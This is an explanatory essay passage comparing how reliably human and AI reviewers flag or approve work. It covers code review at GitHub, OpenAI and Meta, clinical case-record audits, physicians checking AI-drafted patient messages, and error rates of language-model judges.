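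Unlike the gap in agreement, this would be a difference in discriminability between the lower and upper parts of the range. But the accepted papers had a narrower range of scores, which weakens a correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same. If scores follow a bell curve, the logarithm of citations rises linearly with them, and the conference accepts exactly the top quarter, then a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among the accepted papers. The observed correlation of 0.05 is lower, but only by about two standard errors. The narrow range therefore explains a good part of the difference, and the evidence for the rest is modest.

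Some of the rejected papers also appeared at other leading conferences, while others remained on preprint servers or personal web pages. If papers with higher scores reached more visible places, that visibility could have brought them more citations. The accepted papers all had the same venue, so this could not have strengthened the correlation among them. Including the 584 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could not trace might also have changed the result.

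Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since a flawed paper may get more of them than a careful paper on a narrow subject. Reviewers' main score also covered more than a paper's likely influence. Their answers to a separate question, about whether a paper might have a major impact, had a correlation of 0.16 with citations among accepted papers. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a stronger correlation, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers are both easier to review and more likely to be cited.

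Even if low scores are more informative than high ones, they are not reliable enough to rule a paper out. Some of the rejected papers received hundreds or thousands of citations, and only two of the accepted papers have more citations than the most cited rejected paper.

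## Code review by people and by AI systems

A software team can accept every change that is good enough, whereas a conference may reject a sound paper because others are better. On GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request. The reviewer sees a description of the change, the lines it adds and removes, and usually the results of automated tests. If the reviewer comments on a problem, the author can revise the code or explain why it is fine. Once the reviewer approves, the team merges the change into its main code.

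GitHub's *About pull request reviews* lists three kinds of review. "Comment" gives feedback without a verdict, and "approve" endorses the change. "Request changes" is a veto, because the team can't merge the change until the same reviewer approves it, unless that reviewer is unavailable and an administrator steps in. An approval covers only the version the reviewer read. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a team can have approvals lapse when someone later changes the code, and authors can't approve their own pull requests.

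Under Google's guidelines, which Willison (2019) quotes, reviewers should approve a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if it isn't perfect. Approval therefore isn't a claim that the change has no bugs. But the team has to run and maintain the new code, and colleagues who never read it will build on it.

AI reviewers have mostly had less authority than human ones. By default, GitHub's AI reviewer only leaves comments, so it neither blocks a change nor endorses it (GitHub's *Copilot code review*). Since September 2026, administrators have been able to count its approvals towards the number a change needs and choose which files it may approve (GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*). An AI reviewer's verdict can contradict its own comments. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a Claude model accepted 28 wrong patches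 at one setting, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

### How many planted flaws people find

How reliable an approval is depends on how many flaws the reviewer would have caught. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents now make human inspection unnecessary, cites two earlier studies. In one, most review comments concerned style, small improvements or the author's intentions. The other concluded that reviews at Microsoft don't find deep errors in logic. Because counting comments can't show how many bugs reviewers missed, researchers have also planted flaws in code and asked developers to review it.

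Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people, most of them software engineers, 160 lines of Java to review. The code registered users on a website and had two security flaws. It wrote sensitive user data to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Some participants received no special instructions, and the rest were told that the researchers were interested in security problems. Among the groups told this, one also had a general checklist with 22 items, and another had a checklist with seven items that all applied to this code.

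| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

One sentence of instruction made a large difference. The checklists added no statistically significant improvement, even though both checklists contained items that pointed to the two flaws. Participants without the instruction often said they had been thinking about something else, such as the structure or readability of the code. Others didn't know that MD5 was unsafe. Three said finding the password flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed somebody else would do a separate security assessment.

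These results give a rough estimate of how much an approval lowers the chance of a flaw. Suppose that 10% of changes contain a flaw as hard to spot as the one involving passwords, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. An approval from a reviewer without the security instruction lowers the chance of such a flaw from 10% to about 8%. With the instruction, it falls to about 4%. For the logging flaw, also starting at 10%, an approval without the instruction lowers the chance only to 9.7%. A team that reads "approved" as "secure" may therefore be relying on a check the reviewer never made.

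Everyone in the experiment reviewed the same flawed code, so the shares in the table can't show whether the instruction also led people to flag safe code. The participants were volunteers with no stake in the code, whereas a regular reviewer knows the system and may have to repair it later.

More flags can come with more false alarms. In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. This pattern would appear if some developers needed less evidence than others to report a vulnerability. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate.

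### Starting from an AI system's comments

An AI review can direct people to flaws in code, but they may then check only the places it mentions. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 flaws in 12 small programs. The flaws ranged from duplicated code and misleading documentation to errors in logic. The researchers analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, with 24 reviews in each of three conditions. Developers started with no review, a review by GPT-4, or a review that named every planted flaw. The researchers had written the complete reviews themselves but presented them as AI-generated.

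Developers who reviewed the code on their own found a median of 50% of the planted flaws. Those who started from GPT-4's review also ended with 50%, even though that review already covered 42% of the flaws on average. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and found few other planted flaws. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the developers who worked on their own.

The additional issues GPT-4 raised were mostly less serious. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated them 1.6 on average and the planted flaws 2.2. One of the serious bugs GPT-4 missed was in a hexadecimal converter that used base 8 instead of 16.

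With the complete review, the typical developer ended up with all the planted flaws, compared with half for those who worked alone. Both took about as long, because developers with the review still had to check each comment. Every comment in the complete reviews was correct, so this condition did not test whether developers would notice a false one.

Developers seem to have relied on the AI system's comments to locate problems, and they treated the unmarked code as if it had passed. Readers similarly trust headlines that have no fact-checker's warning. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own comments.

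### OpenAI's reviewer, which comments

OpenAI designed its code reviewer to flag problems, and warns users against treating a clean review as an endorsement. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool reviews every pull request inside the company. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. It can read the whole codebase and run code, unlike earlier AI reviewers that had access to little beyond the changed lines.

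A developer can change the AI reviewer's threshold for commenting by changing its instructions. With instructions that ask for every possible issue, the reviewer finds more real bugs but raises more false alarms. With instructions that ask only for serious and certain issues, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more real bugs. Access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code improved discriminability, helping the reviewer catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms.

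Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value, which they define as follows:

Value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Write p for the chance that the comment is correct, S for the cost it would save, V for the cost of checking it and F for the further cost of a false alarm. The comment is worth making if

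p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose checking a review comment takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another half hour. If missing a bug would lose ten hours, a comment about it is worth making when it has at least a 10% chance of being right. If missing the bug would lose one hour, the chance has to be at least 67%. If missing a problem would lose less than half an hour, a comment about it isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

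Under this formula, a possible disaster is worth mentioning even when the reviewer is probably wrong. The case for keeping false alarms rare depends on F being large, which it will be if each false alarm makes developers less likely to read the next comment. If lost trust raises F to five hours, the reviewer needs to be about 37% sure of the ten-hour bug before mentioning it.

The formula also assigns a value of zero when the tool makes no comment. That is reasonable if people check uncommented code as carefully as they would have without the tool. If they check it less carefully, the value should be negative, and a tool that comments less to avoid false alarms will leave more bugs unflagged.

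OpenAI wants the opposite balance in the automated checks it uses while training models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues want those checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they reject some good code, because no developer has to investigate each false alarm during training. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the author intended. A single reviewer used for both training and deployment could do badly at both. For instance, a model that learned to pass an oversensitive check might write overcautious code that is harder for people to review.

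### What the figures on its comments show

OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that its coding system, Codex, writes entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on people's pull requests. These figures are only a rough guide to how often the comments are right, since an author may make an unnecessary change or ignore a real bug.

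A flaw can take a lot of work to confirm even after it has been named, because experts may find it hard to tell which comments are right. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled several times when a comment on Trębacz's own code seemed wrong and it took an hour of close study to see that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also struggled to judge comments on code they hadn't written.

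The lower figure for Codex's code could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on it, or that people care less about fixing it. It could also mean that the reviewer shares Codex's blind spots, since both are the same underlying model doing different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues consider the two figures similar enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened much. But both figures describe only comments that the reviewer made, so they don't measure its false acceptance rate, which depends on how many bugs remain in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comment.

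Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take less computation than writing it. A model may have to search widely to write a correct change, but it usually needs only to guess at particular faults and test for them to show that a change is wrong. They tested a new reviewer on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Additional computation mostly reduced false alarms, which suggests that naming a possible bug took less computation than making sure it was real.

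The test favours the reviewer, because it includes only bugs that somebody had already found. Performance also fell faster on code by AI systems than on code by people when less computation was used. The argument compares flagging with writing code, so it doesn't show that flagging takes less work than endorsing.

OpenAI's developers have begun to rely on the AI reviewer's approval, according to Trębacz, although the company sees fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid, but they have no comment to check when the AI flags nothing.

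### Meta's RADAR, which approves

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, Meta's system that can endorse code by approving a change and merging it without human review. If a change fails one of its checks, RADAR sends it to a person to decide, so a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't block good code.

Many of the changes come from RACER, an AI tool that follows prepared instructions, called runbooks, for jobs such as removing unused code. A change from RACER has to pass these gates in order:

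1. **Eligibility.** The runbook must have a clean record over the previous 60 days, with no production incidents, few reverted changes and few rejections by people. Each runbook also has a daily limit.
2. **Fixed rules.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting controls, and changes that need additional reviews.
3. **Risk score.** A machine learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. For approved runbooks with strong records, the change must be among the safest 50%. For others it must be among the safest 20%.
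4. **Review by a language model.** The model must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as adding tests or removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. One sign of risk, such as a possible bug or security hole, disqualifies the change.
5. **Validation.** The change must pass deterministic automated checks. It then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

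RADAR is stricter with changes by people, which by default must be among the safest 5%. If they pass, the author can merge them before human review, and some that meet further criteria need no human review. Simple rule-based edits, by contrast, skip the risk score and the language model. Engineers vet the rule once, and their approval covers every change it makes. This is close to Dijkstra's remedy of reasoning about structure instead of testing each case.

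RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. The changes it merged had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

These comparisons favor RADAR because it handles changes that were already less likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. In that example, a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before any reviewer has looked at either. RADAR also excludes several kinds of sensitive code and any runbook with a recent incident, so this selection of safer changes could explain much of the fiftyfold difference.

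The low base rate also makes RADAR's approvals look reliable. If one in 2,000 eligible changes would cause an incident, a system that approved all of them unread would be right 99.95% of the time. Meta's approach is still sensible, because it approves changes only where mistakes are rare and leaves the rest to people. But the figures can't show how much the language model's review adds beyond the selection of low-risk changes.

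The way Adams and colleagues count may also make RADAR's results look slightly better. They calculate revert and incident rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, but RADAR merged only 62% of those. If the rest never went into use, the rates among merged changes would be about 1.6 times as high, which would matter more for reverts than for incidents.

When Meta loosened RADAR's risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, Adams and colleagues saw no decline in safety. But they give incident and revert rates only for the whole set of changes, so a reader can't compare the periods before and after. They also acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers would give a much fairer comparison. The closest substitute in the paper is the judgement of experts who examined the incidents and apparently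 concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

### Review when there is too much code

Companies are automating review partly because AI tools produce more code than people can read. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the lines of code per change more than doubled. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at another software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

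By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

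Flagging a problem carefully may take less effort than approving code carefully, but careless approval takes even less, because approving takes one click and flagging requires an explanation. Reviewers who run out of time may approve code without reviewing it carefully, and GitHub records that approval in the same way as a careful one.

AI reviewers may have pointed out problems first and left people with less to say, so the figures don't prove that human reviewers became careless. People also didn't neglect AI-written code in particular. Allowing for size, pull requests with AI-written code received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

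He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But many defects don't lead to a revert, including those that make code harder to maintain, and safer changes may be more likely to carry the company's "created by AI" label.

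Written comments have declined elsewhere too. Bodkin and colleagues examined the public code of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and found that human reviewers now write fewer comments per line on both AI-written and other changes. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how thoroughly people review code, decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code that people no longer read.

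## Clinical audit and clinicians who check AI drafts

Hospitals often review a patient's care after the patient has gone home or died. In a case record review, nurses and doctors read the patient's notes and decide in steps whether something went wrong, so researchers can see at which step the reviewers start to disagree.

Schouten, van Schoten and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, describe a review of 2,998 patients who died in 20 Dutch hospitals in 2019. It had four steps:

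1. **Screening.** A nurse checks the record against a list of triggers, which are signs that something may have gone wrong. Only records with at least one trigger go to a doctor.
2. **Harm.** The doctor decides whether the patient suffered an adverse event. This is an unintended injury that led to a longer stay, disability or death, and that probably resulted from the care rather than the disease.
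3. **Preventability.** The doctor rates from 1 to 6 how strongly the record suggests that care fell below the expected standard. A score of at least 4 makes the event "potentially preventable".
4. **Contribution to death.** The doctor rates how much a preventable event contributed to the patient's death.

Some reviews also include a rating of the care as a whole. Without that rating, a record that leaves the process at step 1 or 2 has not been flagged, but nobody has judged that the care was good.

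### Noticing harm and calling it an error

A second reviewer assessed about a tenth of the Dutch records at each of the first two steps. Nurses reached 97.4% agreement that a record had a trigger and 75.0% that it had none. Doctors reached 63.0% agreement that an adverse event had occurred and 75.4% that none had. Reviewers therefore agreed more on flagging a record than on clearing it at the first step, but less at the second.

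How common each verdict was explains both gaps. The percentages imply that about 91% of the nurses' verdicts were "trigger" and about 40% of the doctors' were "adverse event". Kappa is about 0.72 for triggers and 0.38 for adverse events. The 0.38 is rough, because 40% is oddly high for a random sample when the whole study found adverse events in only about 15% of patients. Lower agreement on adverse events is still to be expected, because the nurse works from a list, while the doctor has to decide whether the care or the disease caused an injury.

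Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) also tested the next step in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*. A hospital committee in Maastricht re-examined 50 records of patients who had died, without seeing its earlier verdicts. One specialist studied each record and presented it to the others, and the committee decided together. The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts.

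| Judgement | Yes both times | Changed | No both times | Agreement on "yes" | Agreement on "no" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adverse event occurred | 22 | 9 | 19 | 83% | 81% | 0.64 |
| The event was potentially preventable | 10 | 8 | 5 | 71% | 56% | 0.32 |

The first row is an unusually fair comparison because about half of the records had an adverse event, so neither verdict was rare. The committee was about equally consistent in its flags and its passes.

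The committee was much less consistent about whether anyone could have prevented the event. Seven of the eight changed verdicts went from "preventable" to "not preventable", which may mean the committee's threshold had risen, though with so few events it could be chance. The verdict also seemed to depend on who presented the case. Kappa was 0.64 when the same specialist presented it both times and 0.03 when a different one did, but each figure comes from only about a dozen events. Klein and colleagues think the main problem is that nobody has clearly defined "preventable".

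A doctor can notice that a patient was harmed without knowing what caused the harm. Duhem made a similar point about physics, arguing that a failed experiment doesn't show what caused the failure. To call the harm an error, the doctor has to imagine what would have happened with better care, because the record can't show that.

A much larger English study also suggests that the threshold for blame can move separately from the threshold for noticing a problem. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) covers 3,400 deaths. Between 2009 and 2012/13, the share that reviewers thought more likely than not to have been avoidable fell from 5.2% to 3.0%. The share with even slight evidence of avoidability fell only from 11.3% to 9.4%, a change that was not statistically significant. Care may have improved, and patients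 were apparently sicker in the later period, but Hogan and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may have become more reluctant to criticise other clinicians.

### How far to trust one reviewer's verdict on a death

For *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), four physicians rated each of 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital from 0 (not preventable) to 100 (completely preventable). The reliability of a single rating was 0.14, which means, roughly, that 14% of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the deaths and the rest came from the reviewers.

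The paper gives 0.68 as the reliability of four reviewers' average rating, but that doesn't fit the figure for one. If r is the reliability of one reviewer, the usual formula for k reviewers is

Reliability of the average = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.14 and k = 4, this gives 0.39. Reaching 0.68 would take about 13 reviewers. The two published figures may come from different versions of the reliability measure, but 0.39 is safer to use.

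Kobewka and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the deaths into two groups by their rating patterns. The model put 8.4% of the deaths in a "possibly preventable" group. If a rating above 50 counts as a flag, a single reviewer flagged 25% of the deaths in this group and 0.6% of the others. About 79% of flags were right by this standard, as were 93.5% of passes. But 91.6% of all the deaths were in the other group, so a pass gave the hospital very little new information. The reviewers were extremely reluctant to flag, with a criterion of about +1.6.

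These results make flags look trustworthy, but the model estimated the groups from the reviewers' own ratings, without independent evidence about which deaths were preventable. The estimates are also very uncertain (the 25% could be anywhere from 0% to 32%).

Flags look much worse in another analysis, *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016), which used 191 British and 111 American deaths, many of which had several reviews. The reliability of a single review was 0.27 in the British data and 0.23 in the American. In both datasets, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of individual reviews. After the researchers removed the effects of harsh reviewers and inconsistent judgement, the share fell below 1%. If many colleagues reviewed the same death, they would therefore overturn most of these flags.

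The two studies differ partly because they set different standards. Even in Kobewka's "possibly preventable" group, half the ratings were in the lowest quarter of the scale. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues asked whether a typical reviewer would think a death more likely than not to have been preventable, and hardly any deaths met that standard. They calculate that a hospital would need 12 independent reviews of a death to reach a reliability of 0.8.

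Organisers can make flags more reliable by checking them again. In the English study, reviewers discussed with an expert every death they considered even slightly avoidable, to reduce false alarms, but did not do this for deaths they had passed. In a sample of 486 deaths that two people reviewed, kappa for "avoidable" was 0.45. If 3.6% of that sample were avoidable, as in the full study, a second reviewer would have repeated about 47% of "avoidable" verdicts and 98% of the other verdicts.

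Checking only the flagged cases does nothing about missed ones, which can be the larger problem. Rubin (1992) compared the verdicts of an American peer review organisation that checked the care of Medicare patients with those of a separate study. The organisation passed 95% of the records that the study judged acceptable but caught only 11% of the substandard ones. Of every 100 substandard records, 67 got through the initial screening and another 22 through the later review. The organisation rarely flagged anything, so its errors were one-sided. The study's judgements could also be wrong, but random disagreement alone would not explain that imbalance.

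### Rating the care as a whole

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues suggest that reviewers rate the quality of care instead of estimating whether a death was preventable. Rating care is closer to endorsing than to flagging, and it also requires judgement. Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues (2019), in *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, cite two reviews of research on how well peers agree. Goldman found an average weighted kappa of 0.31, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. Lilford and colleagues found kappas from 0.32 to 0.70.

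Strahl and colleagues had 19 trained doctors judge 20 medical reports on whether people were fit to work. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.89 on whether a report used the standard form, 0.39 on how sound its overall argument was, and 0.09 on how well it assessed the effect of a person's limitations on their working life.

*Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2010) compared two ways of rating care, using 684 records from nine English hospitals. In holistic review, staff read the record and scored the care by their own standards. In criterion-based review, they worked through a checklist drawn from medical evidence. The reviewers were doctors, nurses, other clinically trained staff, and audit staff with no clinical training.

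| Comparison | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Holistic, two reviewers from the same staff group | 0.46–0.52 |
| Holistic, reviewers from different staff groups | 0.24–0.43 |
| Checklist, two reviewers from the same staff group | 0.61–0.88 |

Reviewers from the same staff group agreed more about overall quality than the British, American and Canadian reviewers did about preventable deaths. This counts against the idea that reviewers always agree more readily about errors than about quality. It doesn't prove that good care is easier to recognise, because the patients and rating scales differed.

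Agreement was lower between staff groups because they looked for different things. Doctors commented mostly on technical aspects of the care and nurses on how staff had delivered it, while non-clinical auditors mainly reported facts from the notes. *Peer review organizations may need to reconsider* describes an American study with a similar result. Nurses and physicians reached fair to moderate agreement about complications, but their agreement about quality of care was little better than chance.

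A checklist improves agreement partly by replacing a broad judgement with questions about what the record contains. In a later part of Hutchinson's study, all 20 hospitals scored well on the checklist, while their holistic scores varied more. A high checklist score may therefore show only that staff did and recorded the listed things. Two reviewers can agree that every item was met and both miss a serious problem that the checklist doesn't cover.

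### Physicians who check AI replies to patients

Clinicians now also check work before it reaches the patient. Many American health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some use AI to draft the replies. A clinician can send the draft as it is, edit it, or write a new reply.

Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each flawed draft. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician addressed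 all four.

The medical information service epocrates reports that 35–45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited. These figures imply that some physicians edited a flawed draft but left the error in, so an edit doesn't show that the physician checked the whole message.

Before the physicians reviewed them, 22% of the drafts contained an error, and about 15% of the replies still did afterwards. The published false acceptance rate is about 67%, but without a matching false rejection rate, we can't tell whether the physicians were poor at recognising errors or just reluctant to change a draft. Reluctance probably played a part, since 90% of them considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe. Automation bias could produce the same result.

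### Errors that leave nothing to flag

The errors in the experiment included false statements and harmful omissions. A physician who reads a false statement has a specific sentence to doubt. But a draft that fails to tell a patient to seek urgent care may contain only true sentences. To notice the omission, the physician has to work out what a good reply would contain and compare the draft with it, which is much of the work of writing the reply.

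Reviewers need some idea of the complete answer to notice an omission, just as they do to endorse a draft. Omissions therefore remove part of the advantage of stopping at the first flaw when flagging.

The experiment doesn't suggest that physicians were good at catching either kind of error. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, so even the one caught most often got past most of them. The experiment used only four flawed drafts and the results were similar, so it gives little reason to think that one kind was much harder to catch.

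Research on clinical notes gives some support to the idea that omissions are harder to spot. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that turn consultations into notes, reports that serious errors persist even in simulations and that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. It also cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking a transcript may be easier than checking advice because a garbled word often looks wrong, and the reviewer may remember what the speaker said or be able to hear it.

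Case record reviewers face the same difficulty. Hogan and colleagues defined "problems in care" to include failures to act, such as a missed diagnosis, because reviewers who look for separate incidents may overlook what staff failed to do over days or weeks. A checklist can help by including questions about expected actions, which reviewers answer "no" if staff didn't take them, but it can't help with an omission its designers didn't foresee.

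### Drafts in everyday use

Clinicians in real clinics seem much less willing to accept AI drafts than the physicians in the simulation. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In the live trials that reported overall use, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one of these trials, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

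Clinicians may leave a draft unused because they prefer to write the reply themselves or never read the draft, so an unused draft isn't necessarily a flagged one. Low use also isn't evidence that clinicians caught the errors in the drafts they did use. In a simulation with 100 invented cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts could have caused severe harm or death. The drafts in the simulation also tended to include more explanation and fewer recommendations for direct action than physicians' own replies.

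Checking AI drafts takes up some of the time they are meant to save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing might cancel that out. Clinicians who worked out their own answer to every message before reading the draft would probably save no time.

In July 2026, researchers at Dartmouth presented an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that AI replies were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested the medication might require changes to her diet. The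 physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

That physician noticed the omission, but the analysis doesn't measure how often other physicians missed one. It compares AI replies with what clinicians wrote, and a physician who accepts a bad draft makes the two look more alike. Training the models on individual physicians' styles reduced editing by 26%, which could mean that the drafts improved or that physicians became more willing to accept them.

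A hospital could estimate how many errors get through by having a second clinician check a random sample of sent replies, much as Pinterest samples its content. But the two clinicians might not agree on what is acceptable. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians judged replies by AI and by health professionals. Their agreement was 0.11 on the quality of the information and 0.012 on whether a draft was usable, where 1 means perfect agreement. Most of their ratings were favourable, which lowers such scores. Even so, knowing that one physician had approved or rejected a draft barely helped predict whether another would do the same.

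## Language models as judges: too agreeable or too strict

When people can't check every output, developers often have a language model do the judging. Such judges are fast and cheap, but their typical mistake differs between studies. In some, they pass most of the bad outputs, while in others they catch nearly all of the bad outputs but also reject a large share of the good ones.

The results are hard to compare because researchers use the same terms for opposite errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) counts a "false positive" when a model accepts a buggy program, while *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) counts one when a model rejects a correct hardware design. Converting both papers' results into false acceptance and false rejection rates avoids the confusion.

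### Judges that pass bad work

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write comments to help students fix 366 incorrect Python programs from 69 high-school assignments. Each model then judged the comments from all 14 models, including its own. People labelled the comments from six of the models. A comment was invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program. About 7.5% of the comments were invalid.

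Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so their false rejection rates were below 4% and their false acceptance rates were above 75%. A judge exactly at those limits would be right about 91% of the time, while accepting every comment unread would be right 92.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5-Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other model, but it also passed the smallest share of the valid ones, 83.8%. Its d-prime is about 1.1, the same as for a judge that catches 25% of invalid comments and passes 96% of valid ones. So Gemini seems to have flagged comments more readily without being better at telling valid ones from invalid ones.

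Other studies have found the same tendency to accept answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, cites a test on mathematics problems in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, accepting wrong answers accounted for 60–65% of the three best judges' errors. The *SLMJury* figure is weaker evidence because it also depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

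### Letting a minority reject

Jain and colleagues tried to make up for the judges' agreeableness by combining their votes. A simple majority rule passes a comment if at least 8 of the 14 judges call it valid. Their "minority veto" rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% under the majority rule, and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones.

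If 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid, the majority rule would catch about 14 of them and the veto about 23. The veto would also reject about 42 valid comments, so only 36% of its rejections would be correct.

Requiring fewer objections makes the group reject comments more readily, but it doesn't make any judge better at spotting invalid ones. The best number depends on the judges and the task, and Jain and colleagues used the human labels to help choose four. A lower number could have caught more invalid comments, but not the 26% that all 14 judges missed. Letting any single judge reject a comment could also have rejected up to 42% of the valid comments, since all 14 judges approved only 58% of them.

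The two rules also handle missing verdicts differently. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, often because a judge's reply didn't follow the required format. A missing verdict counts against a comment under the majority rule, which needs eight approvals, but in its favour under the veto. Jain and colleagues used the votes to estimate what share of each model's comments were valid. The majority rule's largest error in these estimates was 14.8 percentage points, which fell to 4.8 points once they had recovered most of the missing verdicts. The veto was much less sensitive to missing verdicts, and its largest error was 2.8 points after the same recovery.

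Majority voting among language model judges doesn't reliably improve accuracy, because the models tend to make the same mistakes (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, 2026).

Jain and colleagues got their best estimates by working out each judge's two error rates from labelled comments and correcting for them, much as Lee and colleagues' formula does. When they had labels for five models' comments, the largest error for the remaining model averaged 1.2 points. The correction estimates how many of a model's comments are valid but doesn't identify which ones.

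### Judges that reject good work

Mahmud tested whether language models can review hardware designs without simulating them. The test has 114 pairs of modules written in Verilog, a language for specifying circuits. Each pair has one correct and one buggy module for the same specification, and most of the bugs are real mistakes by AI code generators. The models saw the specification and one of the two modules, and could answer "correct", "buggy" or "abstain". None of the 12 models abstained in the main test. The table shows results for six of them.

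| Model | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
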